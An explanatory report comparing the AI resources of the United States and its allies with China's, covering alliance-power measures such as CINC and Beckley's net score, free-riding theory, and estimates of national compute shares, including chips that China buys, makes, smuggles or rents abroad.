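# AI inputs of the United States and its allies compared with China

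## What is being compared and who makes the comparison

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on scarce resources: fast chips and the plants that make them, money, electricity, skilled researchers and the research they publish. Most comparisons of national strength in AI set the United States against China, resource by resource. Others add the resources of America's allies to the American total. Their central claim is that the United States and its allies together hold more of these resources than China does, including some of which the United States alone holds less.

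The choice of which countries to count can change who leads in electricity generation. China generates far more electricity than the United States, and the gap is growing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds the output of the larger American allies and finds that this changes the comparison substantially. With India also included, the group is clearly ahead of China. It is not obvious how much this combined lead matters, since a generator in Osaka cannot supply a data centre in Texas.

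### The inputs

An input is anything that people use to develop or run AI. Six of them recur in the argument.

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train AI models (set their internal values by working through data) and later run them for users. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the word for specialised chips and the very large data centres that house them. Chip production is a separate input because countries often install chips made elsewhere. It covers design, the machines that print circuits onto silicon, the factories, and parts such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside an AI processor and which the processor needs to reach full speed. Some of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms can do them that losing one would stop the whole chain.

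Capital is the money available for data centres, chip plants and AI companies, whether it comes from profits, investors or a state budget. A country can have plenty of electricity and still take years to connect a new site. Researchers are the people who devise and train the models, and published research means their papers and patents. Published research is an odd input to credit to one country, since anyone with an internet connection can read it, so a count of papers is better evidence of where capable people work than of what a rival lacks.

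Data is not among the six inputs, though it plainly matters. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), an early report on AI and alliances from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), listed it beside algorithms, talent and computing power. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that governments can track where compute is and who owns it, and cannot do the same for data. Data is therefore of little use when adding up inputs by country.

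### Stocks, flows and units

A stock is an amount in place at one moment, such as the AI chips installed on 1 January. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips that factories make in a year. Comparing two sides by stock can give a very different ratio from comparing them by flow. Suppose one side has 100 units of compute installed, the other has 20, and each adds 20 a year. Their flows are equal, but the first side's stock is five times as large. After five years, if nothing wears out, the stocks will be 200 and 120, a ratio of five to three.

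Phillips-Robins and colleagues give both a stock, the share of the world's advanced AI clusters on American soil, and a flow, China's yearly output of AI chips as a percentage of America's. Both favour the United States. But a reader cannot work out one from the other, because imports, smuggling and scrapping also change what a country has. The same distinction applies to the other inputs. Electricity generation (in terawatt-hours, or billions of kilowatt-hours, a year), annual investment and new doctorates are flows, while generating capacity (in gigawatts), pension fund assets and working researchers are stocks.

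Chips can be counted by location or by owner, and the two methods can assign the same chips to different countries. In the Carnegie paper's example, if Microsoft builds a data centre in Kenya, the Kenyan government can tax and regulate it, but a foreign company still largely operates it. A figure is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which method produced it.

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little, so analysts convert them to a common one. The H100-equivalent expresses a mixed collection of chips as a number of H100s, an AI processor that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022. The usual conversion goes by peak operations per second:

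H100-equivalents = the sum, over all chip types, of (number of chips × peak speed of that type ÷ peak speed of an H100)

A thousand H100s plus a thousand chips of half the speed thus make 1,500 H100-equivalents. The B300-equivalent works the same way with a newer and faster Nvidia chip. Converting from H100-equivalents to B300-equivalents divides every country's figure by the same number, so the ratios between countries do not change, provided the analyst measures speed in the same way throughout. But newer chips gain extra speed from arithmetic with very short numbers, which older chips do not support, so the choice of number format changes how much each chip counts. Converting by peak speed also overstates the performance of a chip with too little HBM, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

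### How allies entered the count

The argument that America needs its allies' resources to match China is older than the current AI boom. In February 2020 Imbrie and colleagues argued that a strategy built on alliances gives an advantage over any single country that tries to develop AI on its own. They started with 38 countries and jurisdictions that had a defence treaty or looser security partnership with the United States and had finished or announced a national AI strategy. They then used 84 metrics of capability and compatibility to pick the best partners for each of ten tasks, rather than simply adding up resources. For export controls on chip technology they chose Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands. For pooling government datasets they chose the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, France, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They also noted that drawing on allies'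 capability means depending on them, a drawback that a combined total can easily hide.

A month later, CNAS (2020) argued that China was exploiting its size in research spending, data, scientists and engineers, and venture capital, and that the United States could shift the balance back in its favor only by working more closely with allies.

The best-known totals date from 2025 and measure economic and scientific size rather than AI inputs. *Underestimating China*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Campbell and Doshi (2025), argues that China is the first rival to outmatch the United States in size. Both men had worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, Kurt Campbell as deputy secretary of state. They argue that America cannot grow fast enough to catch up, so it has to find the missing size in its partners, an approach they call allied scale. Their group was the United States, Australia,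 Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, New Zealand and the European Union. Its combined economy was $60 trillion against China's $18 trillion, which is more than three times as large at market exchange rates and more than twice as large after adjusting for purchasing power. They credited the group with about half of world manufacturing, compared with a third for China, and with far more active patents and top-cited papers.

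Campbell and Doshi themselves called the advantage "largely theoretical" unless the members coordinate. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Doshi also distinguished size from scale, which he defined as the ability to turn size into results. By that definition, the $60 trillion measures size. An ally such as Japan can worry about China without adopting Washington's China strategy, and a 2025 Carnegie India study argued that an account of what allies contribute has to include their political will and the risk that they entangle the United States.

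The sum entered official policy in December of that year, when the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) put the economic power of America's treaty allies and partners at $35 trillion and the American economy at $30 trillion, together more than half of the world economy. The strategy does not list the allies and partners it counted, and the passage is about predatory trade practices, not AI. The administration added the allies' economies to America's even though the strategy elsewhere doubts whether certain European countries will stay strong enough to be reliable allies.

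GDP is a poor proxy for AI inputs. Italy and South Korea have large economies, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI chip cluster operating in either. The claim about AI therefore needs separate evidence, which two 2026 papers try to provide.

The first, *2028* (2026), is by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It holds that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and credits this to firms in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, together with American export controls. It grants that China's laboratories have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but treats talent and data as irrelevant without enough compute. This differs from Campbell and Doshi's argument because, if compute is decisive, the allies do not have to outweigh China in the other inputs. When the paper turns from chips to AI models, it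 leaves out the allies and compares American laboratories with Chinese ones. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it competes with those laboratories and wants tighter export controls on China.

The Carnegie paper followed in June. Phillips-Robins and colleagues borrow an argument from Campbell and Doshi, which they acknowledge was made in another context, and quote the White House's figures in the trillions. They contend that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that allies can make up for American limits on suitable sites, electricity, capital and public tolerance of data centres. They want the coalition to be a loose, informal network. Most of the paper's new evidence comes from a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Its main finding is that a year's delay in starting up costs the owner more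 than a doubling of the electricity price would. The model assesses each country separately, so it helps explain where a company would build but doesn't test the case for a coalition, which rests on simpler calculations elsewhere in the paper.

Browne (2026) was still using the phrase "allied scale" in September, in *The US needs ‘allied scale’ to counter China*, to argue against President Trump's tariff war with Canada. Nearly everyone who argues this way counts the allies in order to recommend a policy towards them.

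### Which states count

The allies included in the comparison vary by source. Campbell and Doshi's essay left out the United Kingdom and Taiwan. A September 2025 article for the New York Times, which also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *America alone can’t match China. With allies, it just might* (2025), included Taiwan. Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China*, a later essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Britain. In October 2020, CNAS (2020) proposed a technology alliance whose core members did not include Taiwan or India.

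Such changes in membership make a modest difference to total GDP, but including or excluding Taiwan can decide which side has more advanced chips. Without a fixed default, an author could also choose different members for each input, such as India for electricity, Taiwan for chips and the Gulf for capital. The coalition would then lead on every input, but it would not be one consistent group of countries. This report uses three lists of members to guard against that.

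| List | Members |
|---|---|
| Allied list (the default) | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, EU members, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Taiwan |
| Strict treaty list | Only states that have a defence treaty with the United States, which leaves out Taiwan |
| Wide list | The allied list plus India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states that have technology agreements with Washington |

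An unqualified total for "the allies" refers to the first list and includes the United States. The strict treaty list exists because the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, after recognising Beijing, and has made no formal promise to defend the island since. Taken literally, this list also excludes Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are in the EU but not NATO, though statistics for the EU as a whole often include them. The wide list follows recent American diplomacy, particularly the AI partnerships that the Trump administration announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. Campbell and Doshi count Mexico, but it is on none of the three lists.

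All of these lists are used for counting. Including a state on one does not show whether it would side with the United States in a crisis or lend it anything.

### The two-country view

Some analysts would not add allies' AI inputs to those of the United States at all. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that states are in two separate contests. The United States and China compete for the best models, the most compute and the strongest concentration of talent, and coming first matters between them. No other state can secure the whole AI stack, the chain of resources from chips to finished applications, however much it spends, because several layers are monopolies or near-monopolies with no substitutes in sight. Such a state can choose its form of "managed dependency", meaning on whom it relies and on what terms.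 It also does not need a leading model of its own, because openly released models have so far closed the gap to the leaders within months, though Späth adds that this pattern may not last.

If he is right, an allied total mixes holdings that serve different purposes. A data centre in France may be there to reduce French reliance on American providers, so counting it as American strength would be strange. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests a different total, in which the middle powers, none of which can match the United States or China alone, combine with one another to keep a real choice between the two.

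The chokepoints also put the United States in a managed dependency, though a far more comfortable one than France's. Of the three concentrated suppliers that Phillips-Robins and colleagues single out, only Nvidia is American. ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch, and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, is Taiwanese. A tally of only two countries omits this dependency. CNAS took a position in between in 2025, proposing to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies while supplying other partners with compute a step below that. Membership would then have grades, which a yes or no for each state would miss.

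Governments' behavior does not yet show which of these pictures is right. In October 2026, ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* described two AI blocs forming and other countries trying to draw on both without alienating either. Washington has been pushing them to choose. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, the State Department warned 35 partner nations in a leaked letter that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The letter ties that choice to Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, and suggests that the officials behind it did not consider their partners' loyalties settled.

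## How political scientists add up the power of an alliance

Whether allies will side with Washington is a separate question from how much they own. Most attempts to measure an alliance's power start with what its members own. Political scientists were debating how to add that up long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and they still disagree about whether an alliance's power is the sum of its members' power.

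### The standard index

In 1972 J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a study of whether war among the major powers depends on how evenly those powers share capability. To measure capability they built what became the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014), a statistical study of conflict between states, describes it as the most common measure of state power in international relations and gives the formula:

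CINC = (TPR + UPR + ISPR + ECR + MER + MPR) ÷ 6

Each term is one state's share of a world total. The totals are, in order, population, urban population, iron and steel production, primary energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel.

Suppose a state has 4% of the world's people, 5% of its urban population, 5% of its steel production, 16% of its energy consumption, 36% of its military spending and 6% of its soldiers. The average of those shares, 12%, is the state's CINC score. An ally with shares of 2, 3, 6, 3, 3 and 1% scores 3%. If the two became one country, its shares would be 6, 8, 11, 19, 39 and 7%, which average 15%, the sum of the two scores. Scores always add this way because, on each measure, every state's share is a fraction of the same world total. An alliance's CINC score is therefore the sum of its members' scores, and the European Union scores the same whether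 it is counted as one bloc or as 27 states.

Two of the index's six terms count people and another counts soldiers, so a very large population produces a high score almost regardless of what that population can do. China passed the United States on this index in the 1990s, when China's economy was about a tenth the size of America's. Because the index averages its terms, a high value in one can also make up for a zero in another. That may be tolerable for steel and soldiers, but it would be a serious mistake in an index of AI inputs, where abundant electricity would offset a total lack of chips even though a data centre needs both.

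Singer and his colleagues wanted to describe the whole system of states, and the index is better suited to that than to scoring a coalition. The 2014 study uses it in the original way, adding up the yearly changes in states' shares to measure how fast capability is moving between states.

### Beckley's net measure

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations*, a 2018 article, that indices of this kind measure gross resources. They leave out what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people, and so they overrate countries that are both poor and populous. In *Unrivaled*, a book he published the same year, he compares the right method to a balance sheet, with liabilities subtracted from assets, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a collection of scholars' reviews, recounts. A full balance sheet is hard to draw up for most countries, so he uses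 a stand-in, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. With G for GDP and P for population:

net score = G × (G ÷ P) = G² ÷ P

If two countries have the same GDP and one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score. Beckley reported that net measures predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross ones. He concluded that America's lead over China was much larger than most people assumed. GDP per head is only a crude stand-in for military efficiency, though. Ireland's is higher than that of the United States largely because multinational companies book profits there.

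Beckley designed the measure for single countries. For an alliance, an analyst can either work out each member's score and add them, or treat the alliance as one big country and calculate a single score:

summed score = the sum of G² ÷ P over all members

merged score = (sum of all G)² ÷ (sum of all P)

The summed score is never lower than the merged one. For two countries with populations P₁ and P₂ and GDP per head g₁ and g₂, some algebra gives the gap between them:

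summed − merged = [P₁P₂ ÷ (P₁ + P₂)] × (g₁ − g₂)²

The gap cannot be negative, because it is a square, and it is zero only when the two countries are equally rich per head. The result holds for an alliance of any size, because an analyst can merge the members one at a time and no merger can raise the total.

The next table applies both methods to rounded International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025, at market exchange rates. The scores are in trillions of dollars multiplied by thousands of dollars per head, a unit useful only for comparing one score with another.

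| | GDP ($ trillion) | Population (billion) | GDP per head ($) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.6 | 0.342 | 89,500 | 2,738 |
| Rest of the allied list, as one bloc | 37.1 | 0.798 | 46,500 | 1,725 |
| India | 4.1 | 1.46 | 2,800 | 12 |
| China | 19.4 | 1.41 | 13,800 | 267 |
| Allied list, merged | 67.7 | 1.14 | 59,400 | 4,020 |
| Allied list plus India, merged | 71.8 | 2.60 | 27,600 | 1,983 |

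Adding the American score to that of the other allies gives 4,463, while merging them gives 4,020. Including India raises the summed score by only 12 but halves the merged score, from about 15 times China's to a little over 7 times. The merged score falls because the formula penalises population, and India would more than double the group's population while adding only 6% to its GDP.

A new member lowers the merged score if its GDP per head is less than 1 ÷ (2 + r) times the group's, where r is the newcomer's GDP divided by the group's. For a newcomer with a relatively small economy, that threshold is about half the group's GDP per head. Because India's population is so large, its GDP would have to reach about $34.5 trillion, more than America's, just to leave the merged score unchanged.

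The summed score is the better description of an alliance, as opposed to a union. Beckley subtracts the cost of looking after a population because the same government has to pay it. In an alliance, Indian taxpayers would still pay India's costs, and Americans would not take them on. It therefore seems wrong to conclude that adding India would halve an alliance's power.

But summing also has a problem, because the result depends on where borders fall. If an analyst scored China's provinces separately and added them up, China's total would rise because Shanghai is much richer than Gansu, even though no one's income had changed. Summing therefore favors a coalition of many unequal states over a single large rival. The effect is too small to matter in this example, where the ratio is about 15 to one, but it could decide a close comparison. Totals of physical inputs such as electricity have neither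 problem, since including India can only raise the alliance's total and dividing China into provinces doesn't change China's.

### Pooling strength or trading it

Adding up members' scores makes sense if states form alliances to combine their strength against a common threat, a view political scientists call the capability aggregation model. The model fits the wartime coalition against Germany reasonably well but many peacetime alliances badly. Iceland, for example, is a founding member of NATO with no standing army and a CINC score close to zero. Its value to the alliance lies in its position in the North Atlantic.

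James Morrow offered an alternative in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991). He distinguished a state's security, its ability to keep the parts of the present order it likes, from its autonomy, its ability to change the parts it dislikes. A weak state often has little security and may give up some autonomy to get more, for instance by granting bases or following a strong ally's foreign policy. The strong state is already secure and wants the freedom of action those concessions bring. Morrow's model implies that such unequal alliances should be easier to form and should last longer than alliances between equals, because the partners want different things and can trade.

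Later work has supported the idea of a trade. Turney (2017) examined two-country alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that their design fitted what she calls a complementary exchange between major and minor powers. This is evidence about how governments write treaties, and it doesn't directly show what the partners can do together. Still, if alliances are often exchanges, a total of the partners' resources includes resources that many of them never agreed to pool.

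Benson and Clinton (2011) used a statistical model to estimate three separate properties of every formal military alliance signed between 1816 and 2000: the scope of its obligations, the depth of the commitment, and its potential military capacity. An alliance can therefore have great capacity but a shallow commitment. Sums of GDP or computing power correspond only to potential capacity.

### Why allies contribute less than they could

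Even allies who agree on the threat tend to contribute less than they could. In the early 1960s many Americans complained that European members of NATO were not paying their share, and some blamed a lack of responsibility. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, showed that self-interest alone could explain the low contributions.

They treated the defence an alliance provides as a collective good, meaning that the group cannot keep a member who has not paid from enjoying it, or that an extra member can enjoy it at little or no extra cost, or both. If NATO deters an attack on all its members, Luxembourg benefits whether or not it has bought any tanks. Each government then weighs the full cost of another division against the benefit to its own country only.

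Olson and Zeckhauser's example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs. Suppose, for illustration, that Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence if it were alone and Little Atlantis would buy 20. When they form an alliance, their forces add up to 120. But with 120 units available, each country values the last unit at less than it costs, so both cut back. Little Atlantis wanted only 20 units in all, and its ally already supplies more than that, so it stops buying. Big Atlantis settles at 100, which leaves the alliance with the same amount of defence as Big Atlantis would have had alone.

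This is the extreme case. In practice the smaller ally keeps contributing something, because free defence works like a rise in income, and a country normally spends part of a rise in income on defence. The tendency to contribute less remains, and Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from it that an alliance will get fewer resources than would be best for its members as a group, and that the larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

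Their figures for 1964 fit the pattern fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Italy 4.1%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Based on their table, the United States had about 60% of NATO's combined product and paid about 71% of its combined defence spending. Portugal is the obvious exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 and the second-highest rate of spending, 7.7%, but it was fighting colonial wars in Africa, and much of that money had nothing to do with NATO.

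The model also has an exception for all-out war, when a country may want so much defence that it spends all of any extra income on it. Help from allies then does not lead it to cut its own effort. Olson and Zeckhauser point to Britain, which kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American mobilisation added more and more strength to its side.

How well the argument applies to AI depends on the input. Published research is close to a collective good because any number of people can use the same paper, but a chip running a job for a Japanese company cannot run one for an American company at the same time. Companies also buy most chips for profit, so free riding is a poor explanation for why a country has few. It better explains government decisions that cost one country money and benefit the whole group, such as export controls that reduce sales for that country's own manufacturers.

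### Sum, minimum or maximum

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that members' contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that what a group gets can instead equal the smallest contribution, as when each member is responsible for one link of a chain, or the largest, as when several members compete for a single prize and only one needs to win. In a 1985 correction, Hirshleifer wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is what the group gets. The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum.

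The rule matters a good deal when a country joins or leaves. Take a group of three members who contribute 60, 30 and 10.

| Rule | Original group | A fourth member joins with 5 | The largest member leaves the original group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (sum) | 100 | 105 | 40 |
| Weakest-link (minimum) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Best-shot (maximum) | 60 | 60 | 30 |

A member's marginal contribution is how much the total falls if that member leaves. For the largest member here, it is 60 under the additive rule, 0 under the weakest-link rule and 30 under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a newcomer can lower the total if the group has to rely on it for one of the links.

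The rule also affects the incentive to hold back. Hirshleifer showed that under-provision is much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the additive one, and worse under the best-shot rule. If an alliance is only as strong as its weakest member, that member cannot save money at its allies' expense, because any cut it makes weakens the whole alliance. If one success is enough for everybody, each member would prefer that somebody else paid for it. Hirshleifer suggested that disasters come close to the weakest-link case, and that this helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in them.

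Chip production combines the rules because the links are steps of production rather than countries. Countries' capacities add within each step, and the step with the least capacity limits total output. If country A can design 100 units of chips a year and manufacture 10, while country B can design 5 and manufacture 80, then A can complete 10 units alone and B can complete 5. Together they can design 105 and manufacture 90, so they can complete 90, six times their combined output when working separately. This is the most favourable case for counting allies, and no index built by averaging would show it. However, either country can also halt most of the group's production by withdrawing.

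### How well the totals predict anything

If capability scores measure power, the side with the higher score should usually get its way. Researchers test this with records of militarised disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. Most of these disputes never become wars. The usual predictor is the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC score divided by the combined score of both sides.

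Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes end. They then applied machine-learning methods to the same data. These methods can learn the components' weights from the data and let the importance of one component depend on the level of another. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. When they used it to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues, their conclusion contradicted the original.

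Because the new score uses the same data as the old ratio, much of the ratio's error must come from how it combines the data. This is a reason to doubt totals that give every resource equal weight. The new score's gain over guessing is ten times the old ratio's, but the old gain was very small, so the new score may still leave most of the outcome unexplained. The outcome of a dispute also depends on how much each side cares about the issue, which data on steel and soldiers don't measure.

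*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) combines the two lines of work in a model where each partner decides how hard to fight. It argues that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, because partners free-ride and compete with one another. After fitting the model to data on how international disputes escalated and ended, the paper finds that population and economic characteristics do most to determine how effective a country's forces are, while the type of government and geopolitics matter less.

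Battle records suggest that coalitions have a modest advantage. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports on 492 major battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Nearly a quarter of the sides were battlefield coalitions, in which partners fought next to each other under a joint plan, and these won almost 54% of their battles. One would expect a higher rate if combining forces simply added their strength and the enemy stayed the same. But the win rate alone doesn't show how much strength partners add, because states may look for partners when they expect a hard fight.

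Allies can fight for a long time without coordinating their forces, as they did in the First World War. Morey (2018) recounts that the Western allies accepted a single commander, the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, only after a serious German advance in 1918. Foch then directed all the allied armies in the offensive that ended the war. Large American reinforcements also arrived in those months, so the victory was not due to unified command alone. Morey argues that the allies took so long because states do not always fully trust each other, even when they are fighting the same enemy.

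### Discounting what allies hold

These objections suggest a compromise between counting all of an ally's resources and counting none of them. It is to count the leading country's input in full and multiply each ally's input by a usable share, the fraction that the rest of the group can draw on when needed:

effective total = L + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

Here L is the leader's input, x₁ to xₙ are the allies' inputs, and each u is the usable share of an ally's input, between 0 and 1. The total is the plain sum that Campbell and Doshi used for GDP if every u is 1, and only L if every u is 0, which reduces the comparison to two countries. Suppose the leader has 50 units and two allies have 20 and 10, with usable shares of 0.8 and 0.3. The effective total is 50 + 16 + 3 = 69, compared with a plain sum of 80.

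Estimating u is the hard part, since it depends on engineering, law and goodwill, all of which differ by input and by country. But the formula is useful before anyone has estimated it, because it shows how high the shares would have to be. If a rival holds R, the group draws level when the allies' average usable share, weighted by the size of their holdings, reaches

(R − L) ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

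If the leader has 40, the allies have 50 in total and the rival has 60, the answer is 0.4, so the group is ahead only if it can use more than two-fifths of what the allies have. A negative answer means the leader is ahead without help. An answer above 1 means the group would be behind even if its members shared everything.

The formula calculates the total from the leader's point of view. Another member would get a different total, because the share of American chips that Japan can use in an emergency may differ from the share of Japanese chips that the United States can use. The formula also adds inputs together, but chip production is limited by its scarcest step, so the discount has to be applied to each step before finding that limit. If A leads in the earlier example and can count on half of B's capacity, the pair can design 102.5 units and manufacture 50. A gets 50 finished units, which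 is five times what it could make alone but less than the 90 that full sharing would allow.

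## Computing power held by the United States, its allies and China

By every recent count, the United States has several times as much computing power as China, so it would lead even if it could use none of its allies' chips. The break-even formula therefore gives a negative answer for compute. The size of the lead is less certain. Recent estimates range from about 6 to 1 to about 13 to 1, and much of the difference comes from what analysts chose to count.

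### Location, owner and user

Analysts can count chips by location, owner or user. For example, an American cloud company might own a chip in a Malaysian data centre and rent it to a Chinese AI developer. That chip would count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user.

A chip's location shows who can regulate it, and its ownership shows who operates it. Most people want to know whose models the chip helps to build. Its use comes closest to showing this, but is the hardest to observe because cloud companies don't disclose who rents which chips.

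The owner and the user of computing power are often different companies, even within one country. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using compute equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Almost all of it belonged to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so OpenAI barely appears in a count by owner. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, then converted that power into chips using the mix of processors Nvidia was selling as the capacity grew. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud services in 2025, gave 1.64 million.

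The term "user" is also ambiguous. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. If a Brazilian bank runs a Chinese model on chips it rents from an American company, a count by renter lists the chips under Brazil and doesn't reflect that the Chinese developer has gained a customer.

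### The American and Chinese shares

For a while, the usual figures for each country's share of AI computing power came from a dataset of large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, China 15% and the European Union less than 5%.

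The dataset contains only clusters that the researchers could find, which they estimated at 10 to 20% of the world total. Companies running smuggled chips have good reason not to announce their clusters. Federal Reserve staff (2026) cautioned that the dataset's Chinese entries include only verified systems and are best read as a lower bound.

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a broader count, based on customs records and Chinese production figures instead of known clusters. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, the method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on the way to their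 data centre. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the same report.

The same report gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If 18% of the chips provide 10% of the compute, the average chip in China is a little over half as fast as the world average.

Customs data have weaknesses too. A total of everything acquired since 2022 includes chips that have failed, and a chip that enters Malaysia legally and then leaves for China without paperwork may still be counted as Malaysia's. National totals also don't show how concentrated the chips are, which matters because the largest training runs need many chips in one place. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

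The gap is wider when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from the 63% Epoch AI found for early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5% in total, so the five American companies owned about 13 times as much.

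That ratio overstates the United States' lead, because the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it omits those designed by Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so the chips counted for any owner may not be running until weeks or months later.

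### China's compute, source by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, also tries to count the missing parts. It divides the compute available to Chinese companies into four sources and estimates each in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
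| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022 and probably bought about 198,000, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. When the United States restricted the A100, Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, for the Chinese market. These added about 155,000 H100-equivalents before new rules stopped their sale in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. China bought around 1.5 million of those by April 2025, but they amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. AMD's chips account for the remaining 22,000 or so H100-equivalents.

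Huawei accounts for most of the domestic total. Its 1.25 million Ascend chips come to about 701,000 H100-equivalents, and nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, add roughly 203,000. These conversions use the manufacturers' stated speeds, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether Chinese chips reach them in practice.

For smuggling in 2024, the count uses an earlier CNAS median estimate of 140,000 chips and treats each as one H100. For 2025, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result 200,000 times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range. The median was 312,000 H100-equivalents, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. This one criminal case raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests that little is known about smuggling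 that goes undetected.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain part of the estimate. The simulation covers clusters built abroad for Chinese companies, the biggest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, as well as capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres. It then scales up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

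The range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the four errors are independent, this is wider than a true 90% range, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be far too low or all far too high. But some of the inputs are guesses, so a wide range may better reflect the uncertainty. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

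Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished, so the agreement is some evidence that the total is about right, though Corvino warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, offers a possible check on the article's estimate of 1.8 million H100s, which excludes rented chips. The speech put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second, at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to operations on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but for 8-bit numbers it equals only about 800,000.

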